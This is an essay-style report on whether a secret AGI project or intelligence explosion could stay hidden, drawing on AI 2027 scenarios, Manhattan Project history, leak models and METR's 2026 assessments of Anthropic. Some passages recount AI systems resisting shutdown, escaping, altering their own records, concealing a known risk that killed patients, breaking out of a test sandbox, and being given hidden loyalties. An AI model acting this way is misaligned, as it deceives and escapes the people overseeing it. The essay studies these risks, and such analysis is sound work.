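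The third objection is that employees will talk. The essay argues that people probably wouldn't listen. If a researcher posted online that the intelligence explosion had begun, many readers would take it for the usual hype, and they might also disbelieve a claim that the company's AI could design biological weapons. Evidence that an AI had caused harm would be more convincing. One reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as records of the model doing research by itself or a large volume of internal correspondence. This made the author slightly more optimistic about whistleblowers. The same reader warned that frequent false alarms would make a true one easier to dismiss.

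Data centres are the fourth problem, since satellites can easily see them. But companies are already building enormous ones, and from outside, a data centre serving customers looks much like one running AI researchers. An analyst might work out that a company had far more computing power than its public products needed, but would have to know how many people used those products and how much computing each request took. If the intelligence explosion lasted only a few months, most of the construction would have finished before the explosion began.

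The fifth objection is that a secret project would struggle to raise money, because investors like to see users and revenue. The essay estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have paid for projects of that size before, including the Channel Tunnel, at about $21 billion in today's money, and a $54 billion gas project in Australia. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. These examples show that private investors have enough money, but not that they would invest without seeing the product, since the tunnel's investors knew what they were paying for. A company that sold weaker models while hiding its best one would have an easier time raising money.

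A sceptical reader doubted that AI would make a sudden jump, and thought competition would reduce the value of a slight lead, since cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do. The essay's author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and look sudden only from outside. The sceptic also saw some comfort in the scenario, because governments would know which companies to watch if only one or two were capable of an intelligence explosion.

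### A chief executive with loyal AI

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, shutting down Agent-4 removes the danger it posed but not the danger that a few people will seize power. The government merges America's leading AI companies into one project under a small group of executives and officials, some of whom start to fantasise about taking over the world.

The AI Futures Project describes how a chief executive might give the company's AI "secret loyalties". The executive and a few security staff would arrange for the AI to obey them while appearing to obey everyone else. Since the AI builds its successors, it could make each new generation loyal to the same people. Customers, government departments and eventually the armed forces would adopt these systems without knowing about the loyalties.

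Soldiers can refuse to take part in an ordinary military coup. If drones and robots became stronger than the human army, their loyalty would matter more than the soldiers', and a few people might already control it. A coup might also be unnecessary, because loyal AI could replace an executive's subordinates, plan brilliant political campaigns and give rivals subtly bad advice. Elections might continue, with AI faking the results or manipulating opinion well enough to make fraud unnecessary.

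A chief executive could also use legitimate authority to gain secret control. If the company's rules told its AI to follow the chief executive's orders, he or she could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. According to the scenario, this would probably not be illegal, so training an AI to obey the law might not prevent it.

In this plot, unlike Agent-4's, the AI does what someone at the company intended. The same tests might detect both plots, since a method that reveals one hidden goal could reveal another. But the company's own tests offer little protection if the plotters run them. Tegmark's Omega Team faces a similar danger from a chief executive with hidden goals, though he needs loyal colleagues to carry out his plan. An executive with loyal AI would need fewer people, so fewer could give the plot away.

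Nobody in the story tries to seize power by giving the AIs a hidden loyalty. Some of the people in a position to do so have scruples, while others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The new models also reason in plain English, so their overseers would probably notice a hidden loyalty. The committee then requires all its members to approve any change to the AI's rules, and it lets every member read everyone else's conversations with the models. These measures spread control among 10 to 20 people but give the public none, and they would fail if the whole committee conspired.

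### Playing the scenario

The AI Futures Project has also turned AI 2027 into a war game, or tabletop exercise. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run the game more than 30 times. Each game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Players have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The game starts in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen it. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war. In some games, the governments do too little and the leading company ends up with their power.

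That last result is the most relevant to secret development. It suggests that people who understand the stakes can still fail to take control from a company in time. Real officials might do even worse because, unlike players who know the game is about AGI, they would have other crises to deal with and might not know that AGI was close. But a game may exaggerate how readily governments would use force, because its players risk nothing by starting a war.

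The game cannot test whether a company could hide its project from China, because China has already stolen the model when play begins. The organisers start there because it is the last point in the scenario they consider anywhere close to a robust prediction. To learn about secrecy, they would need to start earlier and give each team different information. One team might know about the new model while another had only rumours and satellite photographs.

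In RAND's 2024 war games, players' advice varied with how much time they thought they had, which suggests that such differences would matter. A company that hid its progress would influence how much time officials thought they had, and so might affect government policy without lobbying anyone.

Games cannot show how likely any of this is. If players invaded Taiwan in ten games out of thirty, that would not make the real probability of an invasion one in three, because the result depends on the starting position, the organisers' rulings and who came to play. The AI Futures Project's games are not independent support for AI 2027 either, because more than a dozen early exercises informed the scenario and later games start from it. Games are useful because they reveal moves that a lone author might have missed.

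### Three companies instead of one

AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, so the company can keep Agent-2 for itself and still sell the best product on the market. If its rivals were only a month behind, they would soon be selling something better, and OpenBrain would lose customers and investors by holding Agent-2 back.

The leading companies have turned out to be much closer together. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

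The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two American rivals one month behind OpenBrain. All three companies feel pressure to release their models and do so by early summer. The model from one rival, NeuroMorph, removes a safety check from a hospital's software, and four patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that the model knew about the risk and did not tell anyone. After protests, Congress requires AI companies to give the Energy Department their best models for testing. Competition therefore gives outsiders more information than they had in the original story, but only after the deaths.

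Having a rival also makes it easier to investigate OpenBrain. A whistleblower still leaks the memo about Agent-4, and the president orders OpenBrain's AI and a competitor's to examine each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has altered its own records. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, while the competitor's model keeps running.

By then Agent-4 has escaped. It works on OpenBrain's computer security, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it and then hides the evidence. OpenBrain and the US government do not notice, and even the hackers don't know they had help. The new version answers the objection that no company could hide a large lead, but it relies more heavily on an AI that can deceive everyone. It also makes several changes at once: Agent-4 resists being shut down, alignment is slightly easier and the government is more competent. Readers therefore cannot tell how much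 of the new ending comes from competition.

### How the forecast had fared by late 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, based on measures such as test scores and computing power. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

AI 2027 at first looked too pessimistic about secrecy. In the discussion of a post on the AI Futures Project's blog early in 2026, a reader observed that customers seemed to be getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies had them, whereas AI 2027 had suggested at least four months. One of the post's authors agreed.

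In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares it with Agent-2. Both models were exceptionally good at hacking, and both companies restricted access because of the danger. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 organisations so that they could improve their defences. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the original scenario's timelines, so it is not a neutral judge, but it had been the most conservative of the contributors. It moved its forecast for superhuman programmers only from 2032 to 2031.

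The comparison better supports the prediction that companies would withhold dangerous models from release than the prediction that they would keep them secret. Anthropic published a detailed account of what Mythos could do, including how it broke out of a restricted test environment and emailed a researcher. OpenBrain gives the public no such account of Agent-2. FutureSearch says the world was lucky that Anthropic published so much.

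Relations between companies and the government have also been less friendly than Kokotajlo expected. He predicted that an AGI company would win over the White House and keep everyone else uninformed. In February 2026, the US defense secretary instead declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to cross certain lines. The dispute was public, and a federal judge blocked the decision. OpenAI, which accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected, fits the prediction better.

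In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this speedup five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

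Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They were among the people outside the companies who had thought hardest about the question, and they changed their minds because of one report. Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They may have been surprised partly because the pace itself had recently changed. But their surprise also suggests that an intelligence explosion could begin inside a famous company, with no plot to conceal it, before well-informed outsiders realised how fast the work was going.

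## Historical cases: how long large secret programmes stayed secret

Writers on covert AGI projects most often compare them with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The AI Futures Project claims that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, a claim that can be checked against declassified documents.

### A secret kept by people who did not know it

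In late 1942 the atomic bomb existed mostly on paper. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses personnel records to show that the project had 125,310 employees 22 months later. The construction site at Hanford, Washington, lost about a fifth of its workers every month. Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or about one American in 250. The project cost $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war.

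Few of these people could have given the secret away. According to an official history, the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided up the work so that people had only the classified information they needed for their jobs. Officials split up the blueprints for the plants, told manufacturers not to make and assemble equipment in the same place, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Most workers did not know exactly what their plant made. Officials gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false explanation, much as Tegmark's Omegas do with the scientists they hire.

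Scientists complained that these divisions slowed them down. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier without them. Edward Condon, another physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory after a month, partly because he found the policy so depressing. Groves believed the divisions made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. It is hard to say who was right, because we can't observe how the project would have gone without the divisions.

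FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* describes the project's leak investigations, most of which seem to have concerned carelessness. In 1943, security officers heard that Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about the devastating energy in uranium-235. They traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. None of this exposed the project to the public, perhaps because people who did not already know about the bomb would have had trouble recognising a clue.

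### What Congress knew and what Stalin knew

The Army first paid for the atomic bomb with money Congress had already approved for military engineering. By early 1944, the Army expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year, and President Roosevelt had his officials brief the leaders of both parties.

| When | Who learned about the project | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | Soviet intelligence | Britain and the United States were discussing a bomb |
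| February 1944 | Three leaders of the House | The bomb's purpose, cost and likely power |
| June 1944 | Four senior senators | The same |
| February 1945 | A House spending subcommittee | $1.2 billion spent so far, but not on what |
| May 1945 | Five House members | What they saw on a two-day tour of the Tennessee plants |
| August 1945 | The public | The United States had dropped an atomic bomb |

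Other members of Congress knew that something expensive was going on. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, reported growing impatience among them and rumours of great waste. Even Robert Patterson, the War Department's second-ranking civilian, told three congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project. The department had already refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, visit Hanford.

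Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman who helped oversee military spending, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more about the project. Patterson suggested showing him what it had spent on land, housing and roads, which would reveal nothing about the bomb. Engel agreed not to object on the House floor in return for a promised visit, and he toured the plants in May with four other members.

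The AI Futures Project is therefore right about most of Congress but wrong about its leaders. For Patterson, getting money from Congress without endangering the secret was a constant problem, but when the War Department told the seven leaders the truth, they promised their support and helped keep everyone else uninformed. Telling a few well-chosen legislators might likewise help a secret AGI project stay secret.

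The claim about the Soviet Union is better supported. According to *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, Soviet intelligence heard about a possible bomb almost a year before the Army set up the project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs volunteered to spy for the Soviets in late 1941, soon began passing on British research, and later sent detailed weapon designs from Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, contacted the Soviets in November 1944. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also spied at the laboratory, and none of the three knew about the others. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet officers never found out who it was.

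The Soviet scientist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American physicists had suddenly stopped publishing about nuclear fission. He inferred from this, without help from spies, that censorship was protecting secret work, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him.

The Manhattan Project's security officers did not realise how badly they had failed. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes an internal history from 1944 in which officials still believed they had prevented any substantial leak of information. An AI company that has caught several spies could wrongly believe the same.

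Germany and Japan heard rumours of the Manhattan Project but, unlike the Soviet Union, never got a spy into it. OSTI attributes the Soviet success largely to Americans and Britons who sympathised with communism and offered their help without pay. So the Manhattan Project does not show that a major rival always finds out. Whether China would learn about a secret AGI project depends on whether it could recruit insiders or break into the company's computers, and the history of the 1940s is weak evidence about either.

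### Programmes that others uncovered

After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which claimed to make civilian drugs and vaccines but secretly developed biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked for it. The treaty provided for no routine inspections. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

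Secret nuclear programmes have lasted very different lengths of time. The starting dates here are approximate because a government may plan a site for years before building it.

| Programme | Start | Discovery | Years hidden | Who discovered it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | About 1973 | 1989 | 16 | Britain, from a defector |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | International inspectors after the Gulf War, helped by a defector |
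| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An Iranian opposition group, which announced it publicly |
| Fordow, Iran | About 2006 | 2009 | 3 or less | Western intelligence agencies |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israel, from photographs taken inside the building |

Estimates of how long a programme stayed secret depend heavily on the starting date. Iran's enrichment programme was exposed about two years after construction began at Natanz, but about 17 years after enrichment work began in the mid-1980s. Discovery dates are also uncertain, because intelligence services rarely say exactly when they first learned something. Western agencies, for example, had been watching Fordow for some time before their governments announced it.

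Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq throughout the 1980s. They checked declared sites while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used but most experts considered obsolete. Western analysts were not looking for it. An AGI project might escape attention for the same reason if it used an unfashionable method, as Byrnes expects.

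Insiders helped to expose most of these programmes, possibly because enrichment plants release little that anyone can measure from outside. A retired US intelligence official told The Daily Beast, in *Iran's Nuclear Black Box*, that an enrichment plant would be easy to hide in a warehouse in central Tehran. A three-year Pentagon study concluded that the abilities needed to find undeclared sites were inadequate or, more often, did not exist, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*.

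### What nuclear inspections suggest about AI treaties

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic. Baker compared the records of three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and bans on tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind has had no known major failure. But few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under these systems, so the record covers few cases.

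The IAEA's older, weaker inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, though every weapons programme they missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Iraq came close, which persuaded governments to give inspectors much stronger powers. Good Authority, a political science publication, reports that stricter inspections tended to go with more accurate intelligence about a country's nuclear programme. Even inspectors who only check the accounts at declared sites make secret work harder to hide.

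Baker draws on nuclear arms control to assess treaties on AI systems that need thousands of specialised chips. States would worry about revealing where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. By Baker's rough calculations, inspecting data centres would cost about the same as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less. The hardest technical task is checking what chips are doing without exposing the owner's data and software.

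Baker also recommends starting with a limited verification system that governments can expand quickly. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA's inspectors began with research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. However, the world had time to improve nuclear inspections after Iraq's violations, and it might have no chance to improve an AI treaty if the first serious violation produced a superintelligence.

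Nuclear inspectors can also measure something definite. An explosion shakes the ground and releases particles, which a network of about 300 stations can detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors could count chips much as they count missiles, but they could not tell from the count whether a model had become an AGI.

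### How the risk of a leak grows

Inspectors could question people instead of taking physical measurements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, but say that the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tries to quantify this.

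David Robert Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that vast scientific conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could not last. He assumes that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. If N people know, the chance that somebody exposes it in a year is:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He treats φ as the average number of leaks a year. If leaks happen at random and one is enough to expose the secret, then the chance L of exposure within t years is:

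L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes estimated p, the chance per year that any one person who knows a secret will expose it, from three real scandals. He assumed that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years, and Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same figure. A scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI, which involved 500 people and came out after six years, gives about 245 in a million.

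The formula gives these chances of exposure for the lowest and highest of his estimates:

| People who know | One year, low p | Five years, low p | One year, high p | Five years, high p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 20% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 81% | 63% | 99% |

A secret known to 50 people would probably survive for five years at either rate. With 1,000 people, the result depends almost entirely on which scandal's rate applies, so the model can't be used to predict whether a medium-sized AGI project would stay hidden.

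The formula also has mathematical problems. A critic in Little Atoms reported that several statisticians thought it was wrong. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, then fixed the version for groups whose size changes. In the original, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. He didn't change the version for groups of constant size, which is also slightly wrong. Because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1, the chance of exposure within a year can't exceed 63%, however many people know. Yet at the high rate, 100,000 people would produce about 24 leaks a year on average, making exposure practically certain. The error is small for groups of 50 or 1,000.

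A more serious criticism, raised by The Correspondent, is that Grimes estimated p from three scandals that all came to light, so his sample leaves out conspiracies that stayed secret. Grimes admits that this may make p too high, but replies that he also counted far more people than can have known each secret, which makes p too low. He thinks this second error is probably larger. That is plausible for PRISM, since most of the agency's staff would not have known about it, but nobody can measure the first error without a list of secrets that people have kept.

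By Wellerstein's figures, at most a couple of thousand people in the Manhattan Project worked at Los Alamos, where many of the scientists knew what they were building. If 2,000 people worked there for two years, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass alone amount to about 750 spies per million people per year, three times Grimes' highest estimate. At that rate, a project of 50 people would have almost a 4% chance of producing a spy within a year. But these spies told only one foreign government, which kept quiet about it. In Grimes' model, any leak ends the secret, whereas a covert project can leak to a rival for years and still surprise everyone else.

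### The secrets that are missing

The nuclear cases have the same selection problem as Grimes' scandals, because a programme that is still hidden can't appear in a table of discoveries. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before its president announced their existence in 1993. Other governments had suspicions, but the announcement was the first public confirmation. Without it, historians might still be arguing about whether the bombs ever existed.

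Iran shows how hard it is to rule out another hidden site. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* notes that the discoveries of Natanz and Fordow made people wonder whether Iran had other hidden sites. In 2010 Iran's nuclear chief claimed that work on another enrichment plant had begun.

The public record is probably also missing some programmes that were discovered quickly. An intelligence agency that finds a secret laboratory in its first month may say nothing, to protect its source, and the government running the laboratory may abandon it under private pressure. The known cases therefore can't give a reliable average for how long secrets last, but they prove that a government can hide a programme with thousands of workers for a decade or more.

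### What would be different about AGI

Groves had to keep workers ignorant because he needed so many of them. If AI systems did most of the research, a company could tell its 50 remaining researchers everything and still have a low risk of a leak. Its data centres would be easy to see, like the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, but seeing them would not reveal their purpose. Congress would also have less control over a private company than it had over Groves. Engel got his tour because the project needed public money, and a company that raises its own money would not have to answer a congressman like him.

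Stolen information would help a rival more in AI than it did with the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union received detailed bomb designs in 1945 but still had to produce the nuclear material itself. It did not test a bomb until August 1949, so the United States kept its monopoly for four years despite several spies. OSTI estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union at least 12 to 18 months. A trained AI model is a computer file, and a thief who already has enough chips can run it almost immediately, so a single theft could eliminate a lead in AI.

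Time may be the most important difference. Other governments took about two years to find Natanz, one of the quicker discoveries. If an intelligence explosion lasted six months, discovery that fast would come far too late. Staff on a short project also have less time to leak. With 1,000 informed people and Grimes' higher rate, the chance of exposure is 66% over five years but only about 10% over six months.

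A secret project can succeed even if everyone eventually learns about it. Truman himself announced the Manhattan Project on the day the United States bombed Hiroshima.

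## Observed practice in 2025 and 2026: what AI companies hold back and for how long

AI companies use their best models before announcing them, as the US government did with the atomic bomb. But in the known cases the public has heard about a model within weeks or months, and some unreleased models are famous.

### How long companies keep models to themselves

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on an AI Futures Project blog. Outsiders learned of it about a month later, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed some of the company's internal documents. Mowshowitz's *AI #162* (2026), an issue of an AI newsletter, reports that the leaked files included a draft announcement, so the leak probably didn't bring the official announcement forward by much.

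Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, notes that the company published a 244-page system card (a description of a model's abilities and risks) for a model it did not intend to release to the public. The public still could not use Mythos in late June.

The public therefore waited six weeks to hear officially about Mythos and at least four months to use it. In 2025 Kokotajlo's group guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it. Anthropic announced Mythos sooner than that, unless it already existed by early January. The wait for release falls within three to nine months, but the guess was about announcements.

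| Model | In use or under test | How outsiders learned about it | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2022 | OpenAI launched it | After about six months |
| At least 52 internal xAI models | By July 2025 | A government employee accidentally leaked access to them | Unknown |
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | By August 2025 | OpenAI publicised its result | Still months away in late August |
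| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | A leak in late March, then an announcement | Not by late June |
| OpenAI's model for Erdős problems | By early April 2026 | It solved three open problems | Unknown |
| Several unnamed Anthropic models | By October 2026 | METR plotted their test scores | Not by early November |
| OpenAI's next model after GPT-6.2 Astra | By November 2026 | OpenAI put it on a chart | Not by late November |

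*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), an essay warning that the most capable systems may increasingly stay inside companies, is the source for the xAI and olympiad cases. Many of the xAI models may have been minor variants of products. For the unreleased OpenAI models, the record gives only a date by which each existed, so the real gaps could be longer than they look.

Governments can also lengthen the gap between a company's own use of a model and its release. By mid-2026 the US government had used export controls to delay the release of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, and had restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The controls on Fable may also have delayed Anthropic's own use of the model. If so, the gap grew by less than the delay in release.

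The gap in capability is harder to measure than the gap in months. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) compared two unreleased Anthropic models with public ones that had the same dates on METR's chart. The scores differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points on an index where Anthropic's models were gaining 29 points a year, so the difference was equal to about three weeks of progress. But dprkay believes each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The gap is probably wider when a company has finished a completely new model but hasn't released any version of it.

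Mythos was a much larger step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis based on the model's system card, estimates that it represented more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months. Anthropic's research may have sped up, or the company may only have built a bigger model than usual, in which case later progress might slow down again. The analysis could not settle the question because it found no reliable estimates of how much computing power recent models had needed, and the 244-page system card does not give the figure for Mythos.

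Companies can also do more than their customers with the same model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. If that is even roughly right, the companies would keep a large advantage even after releasing everything they had.

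### The reasons they give

Anthropic held Mythos back because it was so good at hacking. The company's early-access scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let selected organisations repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Delaney and Acharya had recommended using the gap between internal and public models this way, as an "adaptation buffer".

Cost may have been another reason. In the leaked draft, Anthropic described Mythos as very expensive to run and planned to make it much more efficient before any general release. A company short of chips would have restricted the model at first even if it weren't worried about hackers, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of caution. Keeping the model restricted after it became cheap to run would be better evidence.

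Delaney and Acharya expect competition to become a stronger motive for withholding AI systems. A company whose AI can speed up research has little reason to sell it to rivals. In 2025 Google's engineers were already using a coding assistant that the company had trained on its private data and did not sell.

Theft is also a worry. A country could narrow the gap with the leaders by stealing a released model, but to match them it would have to steal an unreleased one. RAND researchers rank the security of AI projects on five levels, and the highest should withstand the world's most capable attackers. Google said its precautions for Gemini 2.5 matched level two. In 2023 a hacker with no known link to any government got into OpenAI's internal messages and read about how the company designs its models.

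Keeping a model secret does little to stop a thief who is already inside the network, and announcing it does not necessarily make it easier to copy. The Mythos leak, for example, exposed documents about the model but not the model itself. Delaney and Acharya therefore want companies to tell the government more about their internal systems and to guard those systems better. They also worry that someone could sabotage an internal model that helps train its successors, and that the damage could spread to later models before any outsider has tested the first.

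### How outsiders learn the speed of research

Public tests give some idea of how fast AI is improving. METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It later put the figure for Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. If the two figures are comparable, task length doubled three times in about eight months, whereas a single doubling had previously taken about seven months. But such tests cannot show how much AI is contributing to AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges this and concludes that answering the question requires evidence from inside the companies.

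Anthropic's early summaries of that evidence were poor. In February 2026 it published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see.

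METR accepted the conclusion anyway because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for some time, METR had tested it, and nobody had reported that it was automating a whole field of research. Outsiders cannot use such evidence to make up for a weak argument while a model is still inside the company.

In August, Anthropic wrote two versions of its next risk report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speed-up, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with all of this, but also with a speed-up of 1.2.

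The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that roughly doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its overall pace and what it expected from future models.

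### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most detailed outside examination so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models, and Brinsa reports that they never asked to.

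METR (2026) had less to work with in an earlier assessment, of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run its own tests. Anthropic could edit the summary. The company could also have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or removed any passage from it, but it removed nothing.

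METR's November estimate of a twofold acceleration covers only well-specified tasks and has a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. The part that outsiders can check uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
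| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including private evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The published figures alone are consistent with either a modest acceleration or a very large one. METR's confidence that the true figure is near two rests partly on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot check this finding.

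Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is believable, since a competitor could use a list of what speeds up research. But the same reason would justify withholding almost anything the public might want to know about an intelligence explosion, because evidence that research is accelerating tends to reveal what is accelerating it.

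METR could at least say where a redaction mattered, and it disclosed several other problems. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

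### Arguing about evidence nobody can read

Because of the redactions, outsiders disagree about what the published numbers mean. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could have explained the data as a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace, but that this explanation no longer works once the unreleased models are included. If he is right, people who could see only released products could have missed a lasting change in the pace of progress.

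The blogger nostalgebraist disagrees. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, he points out that Anthropic's acceleration is visible in ordinary public scores. OpenAI's models accelerated similarly in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem before answering. Each company's pace of improvement roughly doubled, once. Perhaps Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI, and AI assistants had little to do with the acceleration.

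METR accepts part of this. It thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal at first, in late 2025, but that AI was behind most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its reasons for thinking the cause had changed are redacted, so METR can't fully defend its view or refute a sceptic from the public record.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, tried to infer from the published figures how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she starts from the fact that capabilities depend on both software and training computing power. If only software progress speeds up, it has to more than double for the total to double. Suppose software normally supplies half of all progress. Its rate must then triple:

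0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

If it supplies two-thirds, its rate must rise 2.5 times. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally:

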